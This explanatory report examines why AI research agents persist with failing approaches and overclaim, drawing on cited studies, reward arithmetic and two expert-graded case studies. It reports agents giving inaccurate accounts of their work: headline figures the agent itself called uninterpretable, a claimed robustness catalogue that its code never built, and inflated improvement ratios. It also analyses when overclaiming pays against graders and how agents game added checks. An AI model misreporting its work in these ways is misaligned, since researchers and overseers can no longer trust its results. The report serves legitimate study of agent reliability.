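# Why AI research agents persist with failing approaches and overclaim: missing judgment, poor self-monitoring or trained incentives

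## What research agents do and how they fail

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools to carry out a whole research project. Given a question, it plans an investigation, writes and runs code, reads the results and writes a report. AI companies hope these agents will take over much of scientific work, including AI research, and the agents already handle a good deal of the engineering. Their research is less reliable. They often persist with failed approaches and claim more than their results support. Researchers disagree about the cause. The agents may lack judgment about research, they may fail to monitor their own work, or their training may have rewarded work that looks successful.

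*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows the problem well. The agent had to find out whether a light, interpretable model, meant for small local devices, can forecast heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network. The agent began carefully. It downloaded a real energy dataset, split it by date so that no model could learn from future data, and computed its scaling factors from the training period alone. It then compared a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard neural network for sequences, with two generalized additive models, which add up one smooth curve per input, so a reader can see what each input contributes. The smaller additive model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

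The arithmetic was right, but the network had barely learned anything. R-squared measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is an observed value, ŷ the forecast and ȳ the mean. A model that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.076, where the agent itself noted that more than 0.6 is typical. Beating such a network shows that the network is broken and leaves the merit of the additive model open. (If the 22.4% is a difference in root-mean-square error, the additive model's own R-squared works out at about 0.44, which also falls short of 0.6.)

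The agent's report ends with a peer review of its own work, in which the agent correctly concludes that the central claim rests on "a baseline that is almost certainly broken" and that the headline finding is "therefore uninterpretable". The agent could have fixed this with very little effort by retraining the network or adding a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. It did neither, and the abstract still opens with the 22.4% figure.

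In their standard instructions, Fei and colleagues told agents to reread the report as a sceptical reviewer and append a review naming its weakest point. They did not ask agents to revise the report afterwards, but they did tell them to hedge the stated conclusion if the evidence was weak.

### Agents, scaffolds and trajectories

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called a scaffold, or harness, turns it into an agent by supplying tools, memory, instructions and control flow. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the task and the record so far. The model writes some reasoning and a request, such as to run a program or search the web. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the record and calls the model again, until the model delivers a final report or the budget runs out. Runs in Fei and colleagues' study averaged 92 steps, with a limit of four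 hours per task. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are general-purpose scaffolds from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately minimal scaffold for research, in which off-the-shelf agents choose an idea, run the experiments, write the paper and refine it under light guidance.

A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, code, data, logs and final report. Explaining why an agent failed requires the trajectory, because a report can describe a method that the code never ran, and readers can't detect this from the report alone.

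Either the model or the scaffold can cause a failure, since the two work together. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent that worked on neural network designs over a long period. Its brief listed directions such as combining several models or distilling knowledge from a larger one. The agent read the brief but never proposed these directions on its own initiative. Instead, it kept suggesting variations close to its latest accepted result, which the paper calls "success-chasing". The paper argues that the workflow mattered at least as much as the agent's capabilities, and that the same agent would probably have done better research in a workflow with several parallel designs and explicit backtracking. This is plausible, but it is a prediction based on a single case.

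Tasks also differ in whether the agent can check its success against an automatic score. It can on a verifiable task, such as lowering the error on a fixed test, but not on an open-ended one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much of research is open-ended, because an agent has no score to improve when it chooses hypotheses or decides whether an approach has failed and it should start over.

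### How the models learn

Developers train the underlying models in several ways, each of which could affect how an agent does research. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. It learns a lot of science this way, along with the style of scientific papers. Papers mostly present work that came out well and leave out the abandoned attempts, so the training text contains many finished arguments but few examples of researchers giving up on an idea.

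In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution or code that must pass tests.

For work without such a check, developers have raters, either people or other models, compare answers, and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Raters can only reward what they notice, so if they read the answer without the work behind it, they give a convincing imitation of a sound result the same rating as a real one.

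Research does not fit any of this neatly. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) makes part of it trainable with reinforcement learning. Its system, Replica, has agents replicate papers and rewards them using automatically generated rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. Replication still requires exploration because papers leave details out. However, work can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be unsound for a reason the rubric doesn't cover.

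### Over-persistence and overclaiming

Over-persistence means continuing with an approach after the available evidence favours changing it. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 failed to extract the contents of a large PDF made up of images. It kept loading the whole document into the model's context as images until the model's interface rejected the input, and the run crashed before the agent had written any of its three required outputs. Fei and colleagues judged that switching to extracting only the text would have saved the task.

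Overclaiming means reporting a result more strongly than the work supports, or reporting work that was never done. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two image detectors on a score from 0 to 1, where a usable detector needs well over 0.5. One scored 0.015 and the other 0.15, which the report presented as a 9.8-fold improvement. In another run with the same model, on two historical texts, the report said that the agent had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other as a robustness check. The code contains no such catalogue, only about ten features per text, to which the agent itself had assigned scores.

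Agents also make the opposite mistake and abandon good ideas too early. An agent running GLM-5.2 was working on image restoration when a strong pretrained network took 73 seconds on a single image and then hung. The agent concluded that networks of this type did not work on its hardware, and finished with weaker ones it had trained itself. The cause was leftover processes from programs the agent had killed. It had written this down and added that the strong network might work now.

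Both errors can occur in one system. *Agon* (2026), a paper on a large autonomous research system, reports that the model will drop a direction after one negative result, yet by default it continues what it is doing and explores alternatives only when a person repeatedly orders it to. Kirgis and colleagues' agents similarly retired their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach after that.

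Controlled tests give only partial support to the idea that agents over-persist because of the sunk-cost fallacy, the human habit of sticking with a project because of the effort already put into it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would switch strategy after a record of fruitless searches, which the experimenters had written in advance. A Qwen model switched in every trial without any history, in 87% of trials after a neutral history of about the same length, and in 23.5% after the dead-end history, so length alone does not explain the effect. Qwen was the extreme case, and seven other models showed drops of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. When agents did the dead-end work themselves, many trials ended before the real test, and agents generally switched at high rates in the rest.

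*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the model gpt-oss-120B under any wording or persona. That test described choices in text, whereas the Qwen model had a long record of failed work in its context, so both results can be right. Models also differ. In an experiment on commitment to goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial goal in only 10 of 40 runs, while Centaur, a model trained to imitate human choices, switched more often than the task required.

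A general reluctance to quit therefore cannot fully explain these failures, because agents also drop methods that are working. An explanation has to account for both errors, including why neither decision follows the evidence.

### Three explanations for one run

The missing-judgment explanation is that agents cannot tell good research from bad, so they misjudge which approaches deserve more time and what standard of evidence a claim needs. Kirgis and colleagues' summary of their own work, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists a lack of judgment first among its findings. The self-monitoring explanation is that agents either do not check their work for errors or find errors and do not act on them. Fei and colleagues take this view and report that in 82.5% of their 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw but did not revise its conclusion. The trained-incentive explanation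 is that training rewarded work that looks successful, which made agents more likely to produce it, whether or not the developers wanted that.

The load-forecasting run fits all of these accounts. On the judgment account, the agent had the facts but misjudged their importance. It treated the broken network as a limitation of the paper, like a small sample, when the defect left no finding to report. The word "uninterpretable" fits this account poorly, because a competent referee would have written the same thing.

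On the self-monitoring account, that word is easy to explain: the agent detected the error and failed to act on it. Fei and colleagues stress that a self-review is only more text from the same model, and that nothing in the system forces the review to change the report. This also makes the run weaker evidence about the model, because the instructions never asked for a revision, and an agent that had to revise might have done so.

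An incentive from training would also produce this report. A hurried grader would like both a clear positive number in the abstract and a candid review at the end. In the run with the invented catalogue of passages, an automated judge did not check the report against the code and gave it full marks. That score was used only for evaluation, but a training reward that skipped the same check would strengthen the same behaviour. The load-forecasting model's trajectory cannot show whether the model was ever trained with such a reward.

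Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If agents lack judgment, developers need to teach them what good research looks like, and until developers can do that, people must choose the questions and decide when a result is good enough. If agents monitor themselves poorly, changing the scaffold may be part of the remedy. Fei and colleagues suggest that the system could reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, though they did not test this. They also doubt that any outside check can supply a hypothesis the agent never considered. If training incentives are the cause, developers have to change what they reward, and another instruction to be careful may do little.

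The explanations also lead to different forecasts. Missing judgment would hold back automated research even if agents became extremely fast at everything else. Kirgis and colleagues' summary cites Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If agents did half of the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, research would go just under twice as fast. A fault that better scaffolds can repair might disappear within months, even with today's models. Faulty incentives are more worrying because further training on the same rewards could make reports more convincing without making them sounder.

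## Three explanations and what each predicts

The load-forecasting run fits all three explanations, so it gives no reason to prefer one. An explanation is useful here only if some finding could count against it, so all three need tighter definitions.

Missing judgment means an agent has the relevant facts but weighs them wrongly. It picks the weaker approach or accepts too low a standard of evidence, and it would do the same if the work were someone else's. If the same model reliably judges the same facts correctly in another agent's project, missing judgment did not cause the failure.

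Poor self-monitoring means that the model could judge its own work correctly, but either never checks it or sees the problems and carries on anyway. This explanation is wrong if agents fail just as often when the scaffold makes them compare every claim with the data and fix each mismatch.

If the cause is a trained incentive, the agent can assess its work and could change course, but it does what earned reward during training. This explanation would be less likely if the failures were just as common in versions of the model that never received the suspect rewards, or if the errors went against the graders' preferences.

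The incentive explanation is about where a behaviour came from, while the other two are about what an agent can do now. Both the incentive and self-monitoring explanations would be true if rewards had damaged an agent's ability to notice its own errors. They compete only when the agent still has that ability but doesn't use it.

Fei and colleagues offer a broader explanation, tracing most failures to a missing "metacognitive loop" of checking results against evidence, acting when the results do not hold up, and asking whether the method was legitimate. Almost any research failure would seem to confirm this explanation, from an ignored warning to a gamed metric. Their distinction between failing to check and failing to act is more useful, and psychologists have used it for decades.

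### Detection and control

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) proposed that the mind works on two levels when it learns and remembers. The object level does the work, such as memorising a word, and the meta level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level up to the meta level. Control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or end an action. Control gives no information about how the work is going, so a system needs a logically independent monitoring part. Nelson and Narens also describe how a system can have monitoring without control.

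A research agent's object-level work is running experiments and writing them up. In this report, self-monitoring includes both detection, which is noticing an error in that work, and control, which is changing course because of it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists cognitive abilities for assessing AI systems, similarly puts noticing errors under metacognitive monitoring and correcting them under metacognitive control.

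It can be hard to tell whether detection or control has failed. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They then recalled 49%. Detection failed if the students believed they knew the items, which Nelson and Narens suggest can happen when people judge how well they have learned something while it is still in short-term memory. Control failed if the students knew they weren't ready and stopped anyway. The recall score is consistent with either failure, so an experimenter would have to ask the students at the moment they stopped. Nelson and Narens warn against taking such reports at face value, and treat them as data that contain distortions. The same caution applies to a model's statements about its confidence.

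In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models could detect likely errors but fail to act on them. They asked each model to rate its chance of success from 0 to 1 before each problem, and its confidence after answering. Higher ratings went with more correct answers, so the models could detect likely errors to some extent. But they did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low.

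Cao and colleagues then added control from outside the model. They used 100 separate problems to learn which ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 meant that its answer could be trusted. When the ratings fell short, their software had the model try again, showing it the earlier answers and stated doubts but not the earlier reasoning, which might have anchored it to the same mistake. If there were several attempts, a final step chose one. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9% without any change to the model, and the cost rose from $0.29 to $0.78 per question. Extra computation could explain part of the gain but probably not all of it, because making four attempts at every question and combining the answers cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7%.

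This is good evidence that detection and control can be separate abilities in language models, but it comes from questions with definite answers. Cao and colleagues also found that confidence varied little between attempts at the same problem and was not a reliable guide to the best one. The models were better at telling hard problems from easy ones than good solutions from bad. A research agent needs the second ability. Without it, the agent may correctly rate load forecasting as difficult but still fail to detect that its own network is broken.

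Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether models act on their doubts. Twenty models answered questions and then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The main measure is

withdrawal rate on wrong answers − withdrawal rate on right answers

A model that withdraws only its errors scores 100 percentage points, and one that withdraws answers regardless of correctness scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 39.4 points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Cacioli interprets keeping nearly every answer as monitoring without control, but a model that never detected its errors would also keep its answers. Each model also took the test only once.

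Incentives can also produce behaviour that looks like a control failure. In another part of the test, a model could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli counts as a failure to regulate its behaviour. But a hint could earn at most half a point, so answering directly was the better choice whenever the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet's average score on this part was 0.91, so it may simply have been choosing the option with the highest expected score.

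To act properly on a flaw, an agent also has to know how serious it is. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later considered most damning, but listed them among numerous minor ones and gave them all similar weight. An agent that mistakes a fatal flaw for a minor one will add a caveat, which is a failure of judgment and may involve no failure of control. The failure is one of control only when the agent has recognised the flaw as fatal, as the load-forecasting agent did when it called its own finding uninterpretable.

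### When to abandon an approach

A small calculation shows how each explanation leads to over-persistence. Suppose an agent gives its current approach a 0.5 chance of working. It runs an experiment and gets a null result, meaning no visible effect. Nulls occur with probability 0.3 if the approach works, because experiments sometimes miss real effects, and with probability 0.9 if it doesn't. The agent's best alternative has a 0.2 chance of working. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the current approach works is now

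(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

This is still better than 0.2, so a sound agent stays. After a second null it is

(0.25 × 0.3) / (0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.1

and a sound agent switches. The calculation assumes that both approaches would cost and pay the same, and that the second experiment was a fresh test. Running the same faulty code twice gives two nulls but only one piece of evidence.

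An agent could stay after the second null for at least four reasons:

- It misjudges the test. If it thinks a working approach would produce a null with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, it hardly learns from failure. Two nulls bring its estimate down only to 0.44, and it would take twelve to push the estimate below 0.2.
- It undervalues the alternative. If it gives the alternative a 0.05 chance, it waits for a third null, which brings the current approach down to 0.04. If it never thinks of an alternative at all, no number of nulls will make it switch.
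- It never updates. It records the nulls but still acts on its original estimate of 0.5.
- It updates correctly, but training has rewarded it for finishing. Suppose graders gave 1 point for any complete, well-presented report and nothing for an incomplete one. If the agent has a 0.9 chance of finishing when it stays and 0.6 when it starts again, staying earns more, even if the approach has no chance of working.

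The first two are failures of judgment, and the third is a failure of detection. The last is a trained incentive, although an agent without that incentive could also write down 0.1 and carry on, which would be a failure of control.

All these agents run the same third experiment, so their behaviour doesn't tell them apart, but their estimates might. After the second null result, an experimenter could ask each agent how likely the current approach and the alternative are to work. An agent that misjudged the test would answer 0.44 and 0.2, and one that undervalued the alternative would answer 0.1 and 0.05. An agent that never updated would still give the current approach 0.5. If an agent answers 0.1 and 0.2 but stays with the current approach, either its control over its actions has failed or it has a reason to stay that is unrelated to the truth.

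The same arithmetic explains why agents give up too early. Suppose the experiment is so small that even a working approach would produce a null result with probability 0.8, but the agent assumes this probability is 0.3. After two null results, the agent believes the approach has a 0.1 chance of working and switches. The correct figure is 0.44, more than twice the alternative's chance. Kirgis and colleagues describe very similar behavior in their agents, which formed reasonable hypotheses but quickly rejected them using small datasets and tests too weak to detect much. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too readily, so it was left with its weakest.

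Misjudging how much a test can show therefore explains both persistence and early abandonment, while failing to update explains only persistence. A reward for finishing could also explain some early abandonment, if dropping a difficult idea lets the agent finish its report sooner.

### When overclaiming pays

Overclaiming needs a different calculation, because here the agent chooses what to report. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a strong claim that it accepts and h points for an honest but weaker one. The grader detects an overclaim with probability d and then imposes a penalty of c points. On average, an overclaim earns

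(1 − d) × 1 − d × c

so it pays when

(1 − d) − dc > h

or, rearranged, when d < (1 − h) / (1 + c).

If the honest report earns 0.3 and there is no penalty, overclaiming earns more on average as long as the grader catches fewer than 70% of overclaims. A penalty of 1 point lowers that threshold to 35%. A grader who reads only the report might catch far fewer. If the grader catches 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points for honesty to earn more on average.

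During reinforcement learning, a model could learn to overclaim simply because reports with stronger claims scored better, without doing this calculation or intending to deceive anyone. Developers can change this by catching more overclaims, penalizing them more heavily or rewarding honest reports more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the third approach in a simpler setting, giving models some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

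The best-known argument that current training has the wrong incentives is about factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing.

The derivation is short. Under all-or-nothing grading, a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, then on average it scores

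p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a benchmark gives 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even if it is a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays when

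p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.)

This is the overclaiming inequality with h = 0, c = t/(1 − t) and d equal to the chance of being wrong, since an automatic grader with an answer key catches every wrong answer. Graders of open-ended research have no answer key, so they accept some false claims. Unlike a guess on an exam, an overclaim in a research report can be rewarded even if it is false, as long as the grader believes it. An agent can be certain that its claim is unsupported and still expect to gain, so the incentive to overclaim in research could be stronger than the one Kalai and colleagues describe.

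Kalai and colleagues show which behavior would earn the highest score, but not that any particular model learned it, which would take evidence from training. They also treat an answer as right, wrong or withheld, while a research report can be more or less wrong. In addition, they prove that a well-calibrated model will produce errors after pretraining alone, without any reward. For facts with no pattern to learn, its error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An invented citation in a report could therefore come from pretraining, which makes it weak evidence of a bad incentive.

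### What each explanation predicts

Each prediction in the table assumes that only one thing is wrong with the agent. Detection and control have separate columns because their results often differ.

| Test | Missing judgment | Failed detection | Failed control | Trained incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both ways: the agent accepts weak claims and drops good ideas | Both ways, depending on which errors it misses | Towards the existing plan or draft | Towards what graders rewarded, usually strong and finished-looking results |
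| Answers in a separately rewarded channel | The same mistaken verdict | No mention of the flaw | Admits the flaw, which may already be in the logs | Admits flaws that the main report plays down |
| Review of another agent's identical work | Misses the flaw again | Finds the flaw | Finds the flaw, as it did in its own work | Finds the flaw, if nothing rewards overlooking it |
| Explicit quality standard | Large improvement, if the standard supplies what the agent lacked | Some improvement, if the standard prompts a check | Little change | Little change, unless the agent expects grading by that standard |
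| Outside check that can block a report | Fewer of the listed faults, but no better ideas | Large improvement | Large improvement | Fewer faults that the check covers, perhaps more that it misses |
| Changed rewards | More cautious reports, but equally poor choices | Little change, unless training rewards checking | Little change, unless training rewards revision | Large change without any new knowledge |
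| More capable model | Improvement, if judgment grows with capability | Improvement, if detection grows with capability | Possibly none | The failure continues, perhaps in a form that is harder to spot |

Some of these tests have already given partial results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their agents' records. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results, the opposite of what a simple incentive to impress would produce. Some of the team's collaborators replied that settling early on a negative result was itself similar to reward hacking. This is possible if a negative result is the easiest way to complete a paper, but proponents of the incentive explanation then need to specify in advance what the rewards favoured, because an explanation that can count any error as something graders might have liked predicts nothing.

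Rewarding confessions separately tests whether an agent knows more than it reports. In OpenAI's version, a model describes its own shortcomings for a reward that depends only on honesty. OpenAI's case for this relies on the idea that admitting a fault is easier when there is no penalty. If an agent confesses to an overclaim, it had the information, which counts against missing judgment and failed detection unless the request for a confession prompted the agent to check its work for the first time. The confession doesn't show whether poor control or an incentive kept the admission out of the main report.

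*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is a simpler test of how models review identical work. It compares how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same error in external text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in external text. Making a model write a word such as "But" or "However" restored some of the correction, so the models had an ability they weren't using. Missing judgment can't explain this gap, because the error is the same in both cases. However, the 14 models were open-source systems without extended reasoning, and the datasets came largely from mathematics. Recognising a wrong step in a calculation takes much less judgment than recognising a weak experiment.

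*Cross-Context Review* (2026) builds on this result and proposes that models review their work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. It also summarises earlier findings that self-correction without outside feedback is unreliable and sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones. The paper assumes that a fresh session removes the blind spot but didn't measure this directly. A fresh session also changes several things at once. It removes the earlier reasoning and any pressure to defend the work, and it makes the model a critic, a role in which training may have rewarded finding fault.

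An explicit standard should help agents that lack judgment, but only if it supplies the judgment they need. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that reviewers would use the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them a review template. The agents still chose poor data and weak experiments. This result doesn't refute the missing-judgment explanation, because a template can list adequate data as a criterion without explaining what makes data adequate. A fairer test would give the agent a detailed standard for its question, such as the smallest dataset that could answer it.

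Outside checks have a similar limit. A scaffold can reject a report whose figures don't match its logs, which would help an agent with poor detection or poor control. But Fei and colleagues warn that adding a score to fix bad methods creates a new target for the agent to game. When a check brings an improvement, researchers therefore also need to look for faults it didn't cover. If those have become more common, an incentive is probably contributing.

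Fei and colleagues doubt that more capable models will make fewer unsupported claims, because agents already have the ability to catch them. The agent wrote both the report and the files that contradict it, so it only has to compare them. Cacioli's results on model size are mixed. On the part of the tests designed to measure calibration, larger GPT-5.4 models were better at withdrawing wrong answers, larger Qwen models were worse, and size made almost no difference among Gemma models. The most accurate models overall were often not the best at recognising their errors. These results suggest that self-monitoring doesn't reliably improve with size, but they come from single runs on short questions and can't establish whether the same is true of research agents.

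No single test separates all the explanations. Failed detection and a trained incentive both predict that an agent will miss or leave a flaw in its own work but find the same kind of flaw in another agent's. Having the agent report flaws in a separately rewarded channel can help tell the two apart, because an agent can't admit to a flaw it never detected. Similarly, an outside check improves results whether the agent has poor detection or poor control. Only the trajectory shows whether the agent had noticed the flaw before the check.

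### Causes outside the three explanations

An agent may also fail because it has lost information. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long projects the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. A warning from the second day may be gone by the fourth. Kirgis and colleagues saw their agents acknowledge rules early and ignore them later, and they partly blame compaction. A software bug also forced session resets, 14 in one run and five in the other, and each reset erased some of the agent's context. Yet both runs showed the same kinds of failure, so the resets were probably not the main cause. If lost context were the explanation, failures should increase with the length of a run and decrease when the scaffold puts the forgotten warning back in front of the model. Lost context can't explain a report that contains both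 the claim and its refutation.

Models may also overclaim because they imitate published papers, and so write a confident abstract whatever the results. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce factual errors from their training text. Models could reproduce habits of argument in the same way, although the paper doesn't discuss this. Imitation differs from a trained incentive because it comes from predicting text and needs no reward. If imitation is the cause, a model should overclaim even before reinforcement learning, and should overclaim less in a laboratory notebook than in a paper. Imitation might also explain why models monitor themselves poorly. *Self-Correction Bench* reports that models which saw few examples of error correction in training rarely question their own mistakes, although they do question mistakes from other sources.

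Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents misjudge time for a related reason. The models learned from human writing, in which revising a paper takes days, but an agent can make hundreds of revisions in a few hours. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agent may simply have underestimated what it could still achieve, though from outside this looks like poor motivation or poor control.

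The task itself can demand too much. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave their agents no way to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. They acknowledge that this may have pushed one agent to write up a negative result. In the overclaiming calculation, the agent had no honest option worth h points. If the task caused the failures, offering that option should reduce them, even with the same model and scaffold. But the requirement doesn't explain why the agents didn't try something else first. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent, so the agents could have started over.

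Pressure from limited resources may also explain these failures. Fei and colleagues ran their agents under fixed limits on time and text, and say they can't rule out that these limits contributed to shallow searches and early stopping. But agents can fail in these ways without running short, as they did in Kirgis and colleagues' runs, where they left budget unspent. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task with different budgets.

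### How the causes produce one another

Training incentives can make a model worse at detecting its own errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model that scores the language model's answers, so the language model learns to appear confident and ends up overestimating how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. A model changed in this way might fail to notice its errors even when it has good reason to look for them.

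Poor judgment can in turn create bad incentives. The detection rate d depends on the grader, and developers increasingly use models as graders. A grader with the same weaknesses as the agent will miss the mistakes the agent tends to make. Training will then reward those mistakes, turning honest errors of judgment into habits.

Poor control can also keep an agent from acquiring judgment. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the agent produces. If the agent almost never abandons a project and starts again, training contains few successful restarts to reward, and the agent has little chance to learn when restarting is worthwhile.

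If rewarding confidence during training has damaged a model's ability to detect its errors, removing the incentive afterwards does not restore that ability. The model may still admit no mistakes when an experimenter tells it that there is no penalty for admitting them, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that incentives played no part.

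## Case studies graded by experts

The most detailed evidence on these failures comes from projects in which experts graded the result and researchers then read the logs to see how the agent got there. Kirgis and colleagues did this most thoroughly. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and asked each paper's authors for a central question from it. Agents wrote their own papers on these questions, and the original authors graded them as they would grade conference submissions. The original papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

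Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They prefer it to anonymous peer review, which other groups have used to test automated research, because peer review is noisy. Two NeurIPS committees given the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of them. Peer reviewers are also easier to fool than someone who has spent months on the same question, and a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

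Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had its own virtual machine, web access, GPU credit and $3,000 for model use. It could also start subagents, which are instances of the model with a separate context. One subagent served as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a review template. The agents could also send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The agents had 120 hours, and later another 24, because the researchers wanted to see the best the agents could do. Apart from adding time, the researchers intervened only to fix a scaffold bug and to ask for a more readable final draft.

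### The personas project

Language models show personas, or stable patterns of behaviour. One question was whether researchers can treat personas as positions in a space of traits and control them by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. For example, if developers fine-tune a model to be cheerful and subtract the old weights from the new ones, the difference is a direction for cheerfulness. The main alternative, activation steering, changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its weights.

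The agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in pilot runs, so they barred this one from starting its paper for 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent tried only one of the three methods, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours.

The agent set out to show that training a trait also changes behaviour that the training did not target. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim and used its computing power to repeat the negative finding on Qwen models of several sizes and on Llama 3. As with its early choice of method, it relied too heavily on a small test.

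The referee gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the referee wanted. In one, it gave a rival steering method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. The agent accepted the result and rewrote the claim. It spent the extra day on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure. By the end it had used little more than a third of its model budget.

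David Africa, one of the original authors, scored the paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". He objected mostly to the agent's early choices. It had picked five traits by hand, among them formal and verbose, and its results did not extend to a set of ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so the count can be high even when there is little control. He did value one result, that a model can pick up the style of a misaligned model without giving very misaligned answers or taking misaligned actions.

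### The tabular project

The other question was about prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. A user supplies labelled examples and new cases, and the network labels the new cases in a single pass without further training. Its accuracy falls without warning when the new cases stop resembling the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this drop but ignore harmless changes in the data. It could inspect the network's internals, and its method had to use a property specific to these networks.

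The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It never resumed the search. Instead, it argued that no detector of the required kind could exist, wrote a paper on this negative result, and offered a simpler detector that used only the network's predictions.

Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, gave it 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". He called the step from a few failed signals to the absence of any signal "a huge leap". Yet his own experience in the field was that the signals the agent tried do not work. The agent's individual results were therefore probably right, and only the conclusion was unsound. A made-up example shows how unsound. If one in ten plausible signals worked, and the agent picked six independently, all six would fail with probability

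0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So even if working signals existed at that rate, the agent would come away with nothing more often than not.

Nguyen also thought that the simpler detector largely repeated published methods. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 on data with artificial shifts, but 0.60 on real shifts. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful shift above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The agent had used real shifts only in a final set of experiments, to confirm what it had already concluded.

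The agent then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". A replication on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It finished with 59% of its model budget, about $1,770, unspent.

### Accurate criticism, poorly weighed

The referee never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision across the two projects. Its final reviews included several of the experts' main objections. On the tabular paper, it wrote that a null result over "six hand-designed statistics" does not show that there is no advantage, which was also Nguyen's complaint. On the personas paper, it described the traits as hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", and questioned whether a fixed word list could measure verbosity.

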